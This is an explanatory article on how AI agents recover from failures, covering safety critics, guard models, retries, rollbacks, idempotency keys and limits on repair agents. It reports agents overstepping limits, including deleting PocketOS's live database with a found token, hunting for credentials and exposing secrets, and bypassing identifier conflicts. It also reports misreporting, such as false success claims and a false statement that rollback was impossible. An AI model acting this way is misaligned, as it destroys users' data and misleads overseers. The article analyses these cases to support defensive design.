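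Rare disasters are especially hard to find by simulation. If a fallback destroys equipment worth 100,000 units in one case out of 1,000, the average loss is 100 units. But about 90% of the time, a set of 100 simulated futures will include no such case, and the fallback will look harmless. It takes about 3,000 simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A designer who knows what causes the disaster can estimate the average loss more efficiently by deliberately simulating that cause and multiplying the resulting loss by the cause's probability. If the model leaves the cause out, as Lewis's did, no number of runs will reveal the disaster.

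### Three ways to depend less on a long forecast

One remedy is to use several models and prepare for the worst of their predictions. Suppose five models trained on different samples of data predict that the water will reach the generator after 4, 5.5, 6, 6 and 8 hours. The average is 5.9 hours, which suggests that a mechanic who arrives after five hours will be in time. A planner that uses the worst prediction, four hours, rejects the plan. A wide spread is also a sign that the predictions are uncertain. But the models may all leave out the same factor, and then their predictions can agree and still be wrong. The planner also has to use the worst prediction for every option. If it does this only for the fallback, doing nothing will look better than it is.

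Another remedy is to learn from experience how often a situation leads to harm later, without simulating the steps in between. Recovery RL, a method for robots that Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a "safety critic" from examples that include failures. It estimates the discounted chance of a future violation as

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the state already violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the estimate for the robot's intended action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over. The critic can give a quick warning about a danger many steps away, but it too has a discount. At 0.99 per minute, a certain flood in six hours gets a risk of only 0.027, which would pass a threshold of 0.1. It also needs examples of the harm, and few owners have flooded enough generators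 to provide them. Finally, the recovery policy can itself be the dangerous choice, so the designer should check that its estimated risk is lower.

*DreamGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the risk so far and updates it at each step, so the system doesn't have to run a large model before every action to predict what might follow.

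The third remedy is to require that the forecast end in a safe state. If the system can quickly reach an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states it can then stay in, the planner does not need to predict what happens afterwards. With a working float switch, the forecast for the basement only has to cover the time until the switch restarts the pump. The shorter forecast accumulates much less error, but the designer has to prove or test that the set is invariant, and many systems have no such set within reach.

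The terminal condition is the best place to start for a fallback that rarely runs, because it needs no record of past disasters. If no state is permanently safe, the designer can require one that stays safe until the latest plausible intervention, and use several models to check how much margin is left. Learned risk estimates suit recovery actions that run often enough to produce data, such as a software agent's retries.

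### Can language models predict what an action will do?

A language-model agent can also describe the likely result of a command before running it. Researchers call the model that makes this prediction a world model, whether it is the agent's own language model or a separate one. Predicting results this way lets the agent consider consequences that no engineer has put into equations. In an example from *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project working, which removes the immediate error but breaks other services that depend on the old version.

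Models predict the next step fairly well. In *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), three models picked the true next screen from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time. When they had to write out a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the way the software really worked. The two tasks differ, so the drop doesn't measure error per step. With relevant tutorials, 85% to 95% of the plans matched, which suggests that the models mainly lacked facts about the particular software.

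Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small language models to simulate text environments, had agents plan inside the simulations, and replayed the plans in the real environments. In a household game, one simulator predicted 99.9% of next states exactly, and the replayed plans succeeded 96% as often as agents acting directly. In an online shop, it predicted 79% exactly, and the replayed plans succeeded 67% as often. At 79% accuracy per step, only about 10% of ten-step forecasts would be entirely correct, so many of the errors evidently did not affect the outcome. Starting the shop simulation from real search results raised one agent's replay success, relative to acting directly, from 56% to nearly 100%. An agent that can safely check the real system partway through should therefore do so and make a new forecast from there.

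Predicting danger is harder than predicting what the screen will show. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs to test how well seven models could predict whether an action up to six steps ahead would break a safety rule. Several detected a much smaller share of the violations beyond the first step, though the decline was not steady for every model. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions were harmless. For example, if 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a model that flags only five of them and no harmless ones is right 98.5% of the time but misses three quarters of the dangerous actions. Designers should therefore ask for the share of violations detected at each number of steps ahead.

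### Does predicting consequences reduce harm?

The simplest use of simulation is to check one irreversible action just before taking it. In the online shop, checking out ends the task. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if they predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents bought the right item more often, by 1 to 16 percentage points. More checks didn't reliably help. GPT-4-turbo bought the right item 18% of the time without checks, 33% with up to two, and 26% with up to 50.

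Chen and colleagues' SafePred predicts an action's immediate result and its long-term effect on the task, without simulating every step in between. On tasks with delayed risks, it raised the share of runs that followed the safety rules from 93.2% to 100%, or three more runs out of 44. Adding a general safety reminder to the agent's instructions also achieved 100%, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of the tasks. The paper gives a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, which is the same as its figure for all tasks; its other results imply 25%, compared with 22.7% without any safeguard. The main benefit was therefore that the agent followed the rules while still completing tasks.

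In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate guard model that summarizes where a run is heading and then decides whether to block the next action. They measured the average success rate of attacks or unsafe plans across three sets of tests.

| Guard | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| Trained without prediction | 14.9% |
| Trained with prediction, but not using it during the run | 12.3% |
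| Predicts during the run | 7.2% |
| Receives a summary of what really happens next | 5.2% |

Prediction cut unsafe outcomes by about half. Even a guard with perfect forecasts let some through, so better forecasts alone would not have prevented all the rest. The guard also needed information about much of the run. When it had only the first quarter, 28% of outcomes were unsafe.

Zhao and colleagues got less consistent results when they compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for one, and agents that had to pass a prediction check before acting. The table shows the agents' scores on office-style computer tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

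| Acting model | Safety: none / optional / required | Completion: none / optional / required |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Required checks improved the safety score for all four models but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In simulated household tasks, the checks raised the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three models.

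Optional predictions helped little, partly because agents often didn't ask for them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found the same pattern when they gave agents an exact copy of the environment to experiment in. Some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did slightly worse on average when they had access to it. The forecasts in those tasks were accurate, so the problem was how the agents used them.

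Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B with other feedback in place of the predictions. Running each action in a separate copy of the system gave a safety score of 84.7, no better than the 85.1 from ordinary predictions. Reversing the predictions, so that the check let dangerous actions through and blocked harmless ones, raised the safety score to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

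That result matters for fallbacks because blocking every action in an emergency lets the fault continue. A guard for a recovering agent should therefore predict the results of both waiting and acting over the same period. For example, if an agent wants to restart a failed database at night, the guard should compare what the engineer on call would find in the morning after a restart with what they would find if the agent had left the database alone. The prediction should include whether last night's backup would still be usable in each case.

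## Retrying, undoing and compensating after a partial failure

The result of a recovery action is harder to predict when the failure interrupts a series of steps. Suppose a shopping agent writes a short program that adds an item to the cart, creates a delivery address and places the order. The third line contains a mistake, so the program stops there. The item is already in the cart and the address exists, but the agent receives only an error message. If it corrects the third line and runs the whole program again, the customer gets two of the item and a duplicate address.

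Partial execution is a failure in which some of an action's steps have already taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an ordinary bug in the agent's code can cause it, even without a crash or a lost message. In 13,988 recorded agent runs, they found 1,897 blocks of code that had failed after at least one write (a call that changes something outside the agent). In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again.

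### Three ways to recover

| Recovery action | In the shopping example | Harmless if |
|---|---|---|
| Retry: run the steps again | Add the item, create the address and place the order | Repeating the completed steps changes nothing, and the situation is still the same |
| Rollback: restore a saved earlier state | Restore the cart and address book from copies made before the program ran | The copies cover every effect, and nobody else has changed or used the data since |
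| Compensation: cancel the earlier effects with new actions | Remove the item and delete the address | The agent knows which steps took effect, each can be cancelled, and nobody has acted on them yet |

A retry is safest when the operation is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting the quantity in a cart to one is idempotent, but adding one is not. Similarly, if the owner of the basement pump sends it a "start" command by phone and gets no reply, resending the command does no harm. But if the command is "switch", which turns a stopped pump on and a running one off, resending it may stop the pump that the first command started.

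Repeating an idempotent command is guaranteed to have no further effect only if nothing has changed in between. If a delayed copy of "start" arrives after a mechanic has stopped the pump to replace the bearing, it could restart the pump and injure the mechanic.

Rollback can erase other people's changes. If the customer adds milk from a phone while the agent's program is running, restoring the old cart removes the milk.

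Compensation avoids this because it cancels only particular steps. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes an agent system that runs the compensating actions in reverse order. This matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent should cancel a purchase before deleting its shipping address.

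Compensation rarely restores the original state exactly. A refund returns the customer's money, but the bank may already have charged an overdraft fee. The compensating action can also time out, so it should be idempotent too. Otherwise, a retried refund may pay the customer twice.

### Harm in recorded recoveries

Trofimov and Novikov measured how often agents get this wrong when failures arise naturally. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for shopping, mail, payments and other tasks. Each app has a database, and anyone can replay a run exactly.

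The researchers drew 200 failed blocks at random, half from runs with models released before 2025 and half from runs with newer ones. They replayed each run and saved the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end. They used the databases to confirm partial execution in 145 cases, and in 143 of these they could determine whether the recovery did harm. They counted a recovery as harmful if it made a change the task did not allow. Two language models labeled each case independently, and one of the researchers reviewed every case labeled harmful.

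Of the 143 recoveries, 30 were harmful, and in all 30 the damage was still there at the end of the run. Older models account for most of the failed blocks in the full collection, so the researchers weighted the two halves accordingly. After weighting, they estimate that 24.6% of recoveries were harmful, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

| Kind of harm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated an effect | 20 | Creating the same address again |
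| Deleted data | 4 | Emptying a cart that the user had filled before the run |
| Made a wrong new write | 6 | Ordering a product that the task did not ask for |

The researchers tested a safeguard that looks for repeated calls. It raises an alarm if the first block after the failure calls the same function as a write that had already succeeded. Its alarms were correct 91% of the time, and it found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harm. For models from 2025 and 2026, it found 15% of all harm, because more of their harm consisted of deletions and wrong new writes. A first deletion doesn't repeat an earlier call, so a monitor has to compare the state of the data with what the task allows.

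The estimate applies mainly to shopping, which accounts for 136 of the 145 confirmed cases. The databases the researchers saved only partly covered files, mail and payments, so they may have missed partial executions there. One setup with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, supplied 77 of the 143 recoveries. Without gpt-oss-20b, 19 of the remaining 66 recoveries were still harmful. But the study provides little evidence about the best current models, since only nine of the 200 sampled blocks came from models released in 2026.

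The study also doesn't show that the partial failure caused all the harm. An agent might order the wrong product without any earlier error, and the study did not compare these runs with similar ones that had no failure. The duplications are easier to attribute to the failure, because the agent was repeating work it had already done.

### Operation identifiers

Payment services commonly prevent duplicates with an operation identifier, also called an idempotency key. The client gives each intended operation a unique code and sends the same code with every attempt. If the service has already carried out an operation with that code, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the operation.

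This depends on the client reusing the identifier, which the agent did not do in a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov. They replayed 17 of the partial failures and let gpt-oss-20b continue from there. Six of the 17 recoveries were harmful without identifiers, five when the model supplied identifiers and the software enforced them, and seven when the software also rejected every write without an identifier.

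When the model rewrote its code, it gave the same operation a new identifier, so the software treated it as new work. In another test, the researchers set the identifiers for the failed block themselves. The software then reported a conflict three times when the model repeated completed work, and each time the model got around it by using a new identifier. The pilot shows that requiring an identifier is not enough to prevent repeated work, but it had too few cases, with only one model and one prompt, to show that identifiers from a model never help.

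The software could instead calculate the identifier from the call's content. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's name, the type of action, its details and the time, rounded to a fixed interval. Identical calls within the same interval get the same identifier. With ten-minute intervals, a retry 30 seconds after the first attempt falls into the next interval 5% of the time and gets a new identifier. Longer intervals reduce this problem, but make it more likely that the service will ignore a second purchase that the customer intended.

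Trofimov and Novikov checked how identifiers based only on content would have worked in the recorded runs. The identifiers would have matched every harmful write to an earlier call in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, depending on how strict the comparison of details was. They would not have done so in any of the six cases with wrong new writes. They would also have matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required, across 30 runs. For example, an agent that has emptied the cart may need to add the same product again for the next order.

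A call's content therefore does not always show whether the call is a repeated attempt or a new purchase. It is safer for the software around the agent to assign an identifier to each intended operation before the first attempt, store it, and attach it to every retry. The software must still recognize the operation when the agent rewrites its code, which is easier if the agent first lists its intended operations and then refers to them.

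### When checking first is not enough

An agent without identifiers can check whether an action succeeded before retrying it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. When a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models usually checked and did not retry. They duplicated the write in 0.5% of cases.

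The same models created duplicates in 56% of cases when the first request was still on its way. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original took effect as well. When the network delivered a request twice, they created duplicates in 74% of cases. The models received no error when this happened, so they had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking cannot rule out duplicate writes when requests may be slow. If an agent always finishes its task within a time T, even when its first request is lost, it must resend a lost request before T. If the first request is only slow and takes effect after T, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request were lost. It therefore resends the request, and the write happens twice.

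The agent can avoid this problem if it knows the longest possible delay. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of cases.

Identifiers worked much better. When Li let every service accept them, the share of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the 432 cases where an agent resent a slow request with its original identifier, there were no duplicates. These models usually kept their identifiers, unlike gpt-oss-20b in the pilot. The two results are compatible because these models were mostly stronger and were repeating single calls instead of rewriting whole programs.

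Some of Li's other results matter for designers too:

- Adding automatic retries in the software beneath the model reduced the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. (Such retries can also keep an overloaded service from recovering.)
- The strongest models created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check a write (13%) than when they had one (28% to 31%). Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.
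- In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its report is poor evidence that the recovery did no harm.

### Failures before, during and after a write

The right recovery action also depends on when the failure happens. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. It then measured how often an agent recovered from the fault, counting only tasks the agent could complete without one. This separates poor recovery from a general inability to do the task.

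The benchmark has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and cloud services. The main study tested two small Llama models on 12 of these workflows, with a fault that hid the confirmation of a successful write. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simple retrying produced duplicates in 53.3% of runs.

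A later test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 moved the fault to different points in four of the workflows. The table shows how often the agents recovered.

| Method | Before the write | During the write | After it, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Operation identifiers, where the service accepts them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local log of calls, without access to the service's state | 77% | 0% | 46% |
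| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a failure happens before the write, nothing has changed, so a simple retry works as well as anything else. If it happens after, the agent mainly needs to learn that the write succeeded. Identifiers helped little here because most services ignored them. When the researchers made all 12 services in the full test accept identifiers, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

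A fault during the write is harder to recover from because the operation is only half done, and identifiers for individual calls cannot finish or undo it. Checking helped in one workflow, where the agent could see that a new version of a cloud service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. Checking failed in the other three. In one, a leftover lock file blocked further changes to a code repository. In another, the service did not show the agent which parts of a file had already arrived. To recover, an agent must be able to see the unfinished state and have a permitted action that can repair it.

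These percentages come from simulated services with one fault per run, and the results for when the fault occurred cover only four workflows. The researchers also added the check-then-retry method after planning the main comparison. Still, retries almost always failed when the fault occurred during a write, which is a good reason to test a recovery action at several points of interruption.

### Restoring an agent's memory

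Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation, plan and notes. Restoring a checkpoint rolls back the agent but not the effects of its actions on the outside world. If the agent saves a checkpoint, makes a payment and then crashes, the restored copy contains no record of the payment and the agent may pay again. The model also writes the request again, possibly in different words, so an identifier based on the wording may not match the first one.

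Permissions cause a similar problem. Suppose a user approves one deletion and the agent carries it out. If the approval is stored in the checkpoint, restoring the checkpoint can make the approval look unused, and the agent may act on it again. The system should keep its record of outside effects and of used or withdrawn permissions separate from the checkpoint. After a restore, the agent needs to compare its plan with that record before it acts.

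Restoring the agent's state often would not have fixed the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and finds that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

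Rollback is more useful when the test environment can restore both the agent and its surroundings. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, restored both to an earlier point and kept notes on what the agent had learned from the failed attempt. This raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods on three benchmarks.

The agent's notes need care because some are no longer true after the restore. For example, an agent may have noted that it created an address that the rollback then removed. Yu and colleagues treat observations that depend on undone actions as history that the agent must check again. A real shopping agent could just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that the rollback undid a payment to an outside bank, when that payment remains in place.

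### The no-regression rule in Stratus

Stratus, a system of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud services, tries a repair and undoes it if the service gets worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call its rule "transactional no-regression". It uses a severity score for each state s:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity.

The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. For every attempted repair, Stratus does the following:

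1. It records the current state.
2. It runs a block of at most 20 commands.
3. It calculates the severity again. If this is no higher than before the block, Stratus keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, it undoes the whole block and can try something else.

For example, moving work off a faulty machine might raise the severity from 12 to 18 and then lower it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. Installing a broken version of a program might raise the severity from 15 to 30, so Stratus undoes the installation and returns the severity to 15. Because every completed attempt ends no worse than it began, the severity between attempts never exceeds its starting level.

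The proof depends on three conditions: only one agent may change the system at a time, the undo must restore the recorded state exactly, and every block must have a limited length. The first condition concerns Stratus's own agents. If an engineer or another automatic controller changes the same settings during a block, the undo may overwrite that change.

The researchers tested Stratus with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of simulated cloud faults.

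| Version | Repaired in AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Repaired in ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 9 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

Undoing failed attempts made a large difference in AIOpsLab, presumably because each one would otherwise have left more to repair. It made no difference in ITBench. In eight ITBench problems, restarting the failed parts was enough to clear the fault, because the program that injected it did not recognize the restarted parts. Chen and colleagues caution that restarting may not fix real faults such as a wrong configuration. The evidence that undoing helps is therefore six additional repairs in one small benchmark. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed 1,794 studies of cloud and related systems and lists dependable operation by AI agents among the main gaps in the evidence.

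### What Stratus cannot undo

Stratus refuses commands for which it has no undo, or replaces them with safer ones. Instead of deleting a file, for example, it moves the file to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's internal data or an outside system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. An email to a customer cannot be recalled by restoring the server that sent it. (Agents have also deleted production databases, so what they may do needs limits of its own.)

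The guarantee also allows harm while a block is running. Severity may reach 30 before Stratus restores it to 15. The proof leaves out these intermediate states because the other agents do not see them, but customers' purchases can still fail during that time.

The rule protects only what the score measures at the time of the check. Suppose a controller applied it to the basement pump, and the score counted only active alarms. Stopping the pump would silence the bearing alarm and lower the severity from 1 to 0, so the controller would keep the change. Six hours later the water would reach the generator. To prevent this, the score would have to include the expected flood, or the controller would have to recheck the water level before the six hours were up and still be able to restart the pump.

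### Holding back writes until the block succeeds

Another way to deal with partial execution is to delay the writes. The system records each change the agent's program requests and sends the changes only after the whole program has finished without an error. In the shopping example, the mistake in the third line would stop the program before the item or the address had reached the shop. The agent could then correct its code and start again with nothing to clean up.

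Trofimov and Novikov mention this method as a classical alternative but do not test it. It would prevent duplicates caused by bugs in the middle of a block, but if the block ran without an error, the system would still send a wrong order along with everything else.

Holding back writes also shortens the period in which partial execution can occur. Suppose 10% of blocks contain a bug that stops them after the first write, and each of three writes has a 1% chance of failing when the system sends it. About 12% of blocks end in partial execution if the program sends its writes immediately, compared with about 2% if the system holds them back. The remaining cases occur because the second or third write can still fail after the first has succeeded. Eliminating them would require services that can accept or reject all three writes together.

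Some programs cannot wait, because the order may need an address number that the shop assigns only when it creates the address, or the item may sell out while the system holds the request. Waiting poses a more basic problem for repairs to a running service, because an engineer often can't tell whether a new setting works until the service uses it. Stratus's approach suits such repairs better if the change is reversible and customers can tolerate a brief failure.

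A designer can combine the two methods by putting the reversible steps first and the irreversible one as late as possible. The shopping agent would set the cart's quantity, create the address and check both before placing the order with a stored identifier. If anything fails before the order is placed, the agent can undo the earlier steps. If the receipt fails to send afterwards, the agent should resend it and leave the order alone.

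## Limiting what a repairing AI agent may do

Leaving the irreversible step until last helps only if the agent keeps to the planned steps. When something unexpected blocks a step, an agent with broad access can improvise a repair using any command or password it finds. Whoever deploys it therefore has to decide beforehand which repairs it may carry out alone, and make sure it cannot carry out the others.

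### Failures reported during bug fixing and setup

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) analyzes safety failures that users reported on the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted to narrow 16,586 reports to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of these as safety failures. The reviewers rated 176 as high severity (severe but recoverable) and 150 as critical (immediate and irreversible harm). More than 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up software.

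In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long debugging session and added 555 lines that did not work. In another, an agent ran into an authorization error, searched the developer's computer for credentials, and exposed the secrets in an outside service's logs.

These figures don't give a failure rate. The 547 out of 16,586 (3.3%) is a share of problem reports, and nobody counted the tasks that agents finished without trouble. People are also more likely to report severe failures than mild ones. If bug fixing and setup make up 65% of what people use these agents for, they are no riskier than other work. Setup is also often ordinary work rather than recovery.

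Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that when agents can't finish a task, they tend to make unauthorized changes or falsely claim success instead of stopping. The reports contain many examples, including 155 unauthorized changes during bug fixing. But people would rarely have had reason to report an agent that stopped safely, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents stop.

### Deletions meant as repairs

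On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described the events the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
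2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume with the live database without asking for confirmation.

According to Crane, the agent encountered the credential mismatch during other work, and nobody asked it to delete anything. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with him, gives the same account. Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also describes the deletion as a step "toward fixing something unrelated". The deletion was therefore a recovery action that nobody had requested, triggered by the credential mismatch. Some news reports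 differ, saying that PocketOS had asked the agent to fix the credentials.

None of these accounts explains how deleting a volume would have fixed the credentials. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow's article cautions that a fluent explanation produced afterwards may be unrelated to what caused the action.

On Saturday morning, customers came to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest of the data. If the agent had done nothing, PocketOS would have had only a login problem in a test environment, so almost all of this harm was excess harm.

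In a second case, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway user johanstivenrengifo describes asking the company's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups, and set up an empty database in their place. An automatic check for the original error could have counted this repair as a success, because an empty database may still accept connections. Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent holds destructive operations for the user to review. Either that safeguard did not work here, or the user approved the change without realizing what it would remove.

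### A procedure for repairs

An agent that finds a fault should work through these steps in order:

1. Observe. The agent has read-only access until it has established what failed and what the proposed repair would change. At PocketOS, looking up which environments used the volume would probably have been enough to prevent the deletion. This step also helps with agents that repair things that were never broken.
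2. Contain the fault. The agent may pause a failing job or cut off a faulty service. If nothing is getting worse, as with a login problem in a test environment, it can stop and report.
3. Prefer a repair that someone can undo. For example, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a command that restores a database to an earlier time by creating a separate copy. The original stays in place in case the restore was a mistake.
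4. Check that a recent backup exists outside the agent's reach, under credentials that the agent does not have.
5. Ask a person before any irreversible step.

The service that carries out the agent's commands, or software between that service and the agent, has to enforce these rules, because an agent may not follow them if they are only in its instructions. PocketOS's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user had asked for them. In the tests for *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models had instructions to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. They acted without asking in 38.8% of those runs, and the lowest rate for any model was 20%.

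Restricting the agent's tokens helps, but how much depends on which restrictions the service offers. PocketOS's token covered its whole Railway account, although Railway also offered narrower tokens. But The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even a token limited to one environment could do anything there. A token meant for changing live web addresses could therefore still delete the live database.

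Crane suggests requiring the caller to type the volume's name, or requesting approval by text message. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, so approval through a separate channel that the agent cannot use is much safer.

### Deciding whether a call is reversible

To enforce approval, the software must identify which calls need it. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts the tools an agent can call into four classes, each with its own rule.

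| Class | What the call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates something from its inputs alone | Work out next Friday's date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a calendar event | Read the current data first |
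| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email or place an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

Whether an action is destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it is destructive because once people have read the message, that can't be undone. Kovalenko and Redchych record separately whether a call is idempotent, since a call that is safe to repeat, such as cancelling an order, can still be irreversible.

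The designer should not leave the classification to the agent. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* how an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database and then told the customer that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. Labels from a tool's maker are more useful, but the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, treats them as advisory.

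A fixed label for each tool can also be wrong, because whether someone can undo a call often depends on the circumstances.

Until the PocketOS incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but a deletion made through its programming interface (API) was immediate and permanent. A Railway employee confirmed this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, after a customer lost a volume on April 13. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for API deletions.

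Backups can reverse a deletion only if the deletion leaves them intact. According to Railway's *Backups*, the service keeps daily copies for six days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. But Crane quotes a warning in the documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Treating a deletion as irreversible is sensible unless the customer has a separate copy and knows how to restore it.

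The time limit for undoing an action also matters. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes permanent on Sunday afternoon, before staff who don't work weekends can notice it. Each reversible action should therefore have a recorded time limit, so the designer can compare it with how long people take to notice a mistake.

Rotating a key means creating a new one and disabling the old one, and these two actions carry different risks. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that creating a new password for a database at Prisma, a database company, does not disable the old one. Creating a new key is easy to undo, but it does not stop someone who has stolen the old key. Disabling the old key stops the thief but also cuts off every program that still uses it. For routine maintenance, the agent can create the new key,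 install it everywhere and check that it works, then leave a person to approve disabling the old one.

An agent cannot fully undo a message it has sent, because a correction does not make people forget the first one. The software can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so that they can still be cancelled.

### Blocking calls that are hard to reverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a way to undo each call before allowing it. A person first describes how to reverse every tool that changes something, and gives each description a confidence w between 0 and 1. Each step then gets a score:

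- w if another call reverses it exactly
- w if a call reverses it under some condition and that condition currently holds, otherwise 0
- w × (1 − loss) if another call compensates for it only partly, such as a cancellation with a fee
- 0 if it uses something up for good
- 0 if it has an effect outside the system.

The score for a sequence of steps is the lowest score of any step in it, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. For example, it blocks a sequence whose steps score 1, 0.9 and 0.7. The condition for deleting a volume could be that a recent backup exists elsewhere. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so the deletion would have scored 0.

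Taking the minimum fails to account for small losses that accumulate. Twenty cancellations that each lose a tenth of the value still score 0.9 together.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service tasks with six models, making 150 attempts for each combination of model and industry. With the gate, the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. The table shows two of the smaller models and the two that did best without the gate.

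| Model | Airline: without / with gate | Retail: without / with gate | Telecom: without / with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 / 0.47 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.09 / 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.27 |

The two stronger models lost more than half of their reward in the retail tasks. A likely reason is that the gate blocks hard-to-reverse actions even when customers ask for them, as they often do in a shop. The weaker models gained in the airline tasks, perhaps because more of their blocked calls were mistakes.

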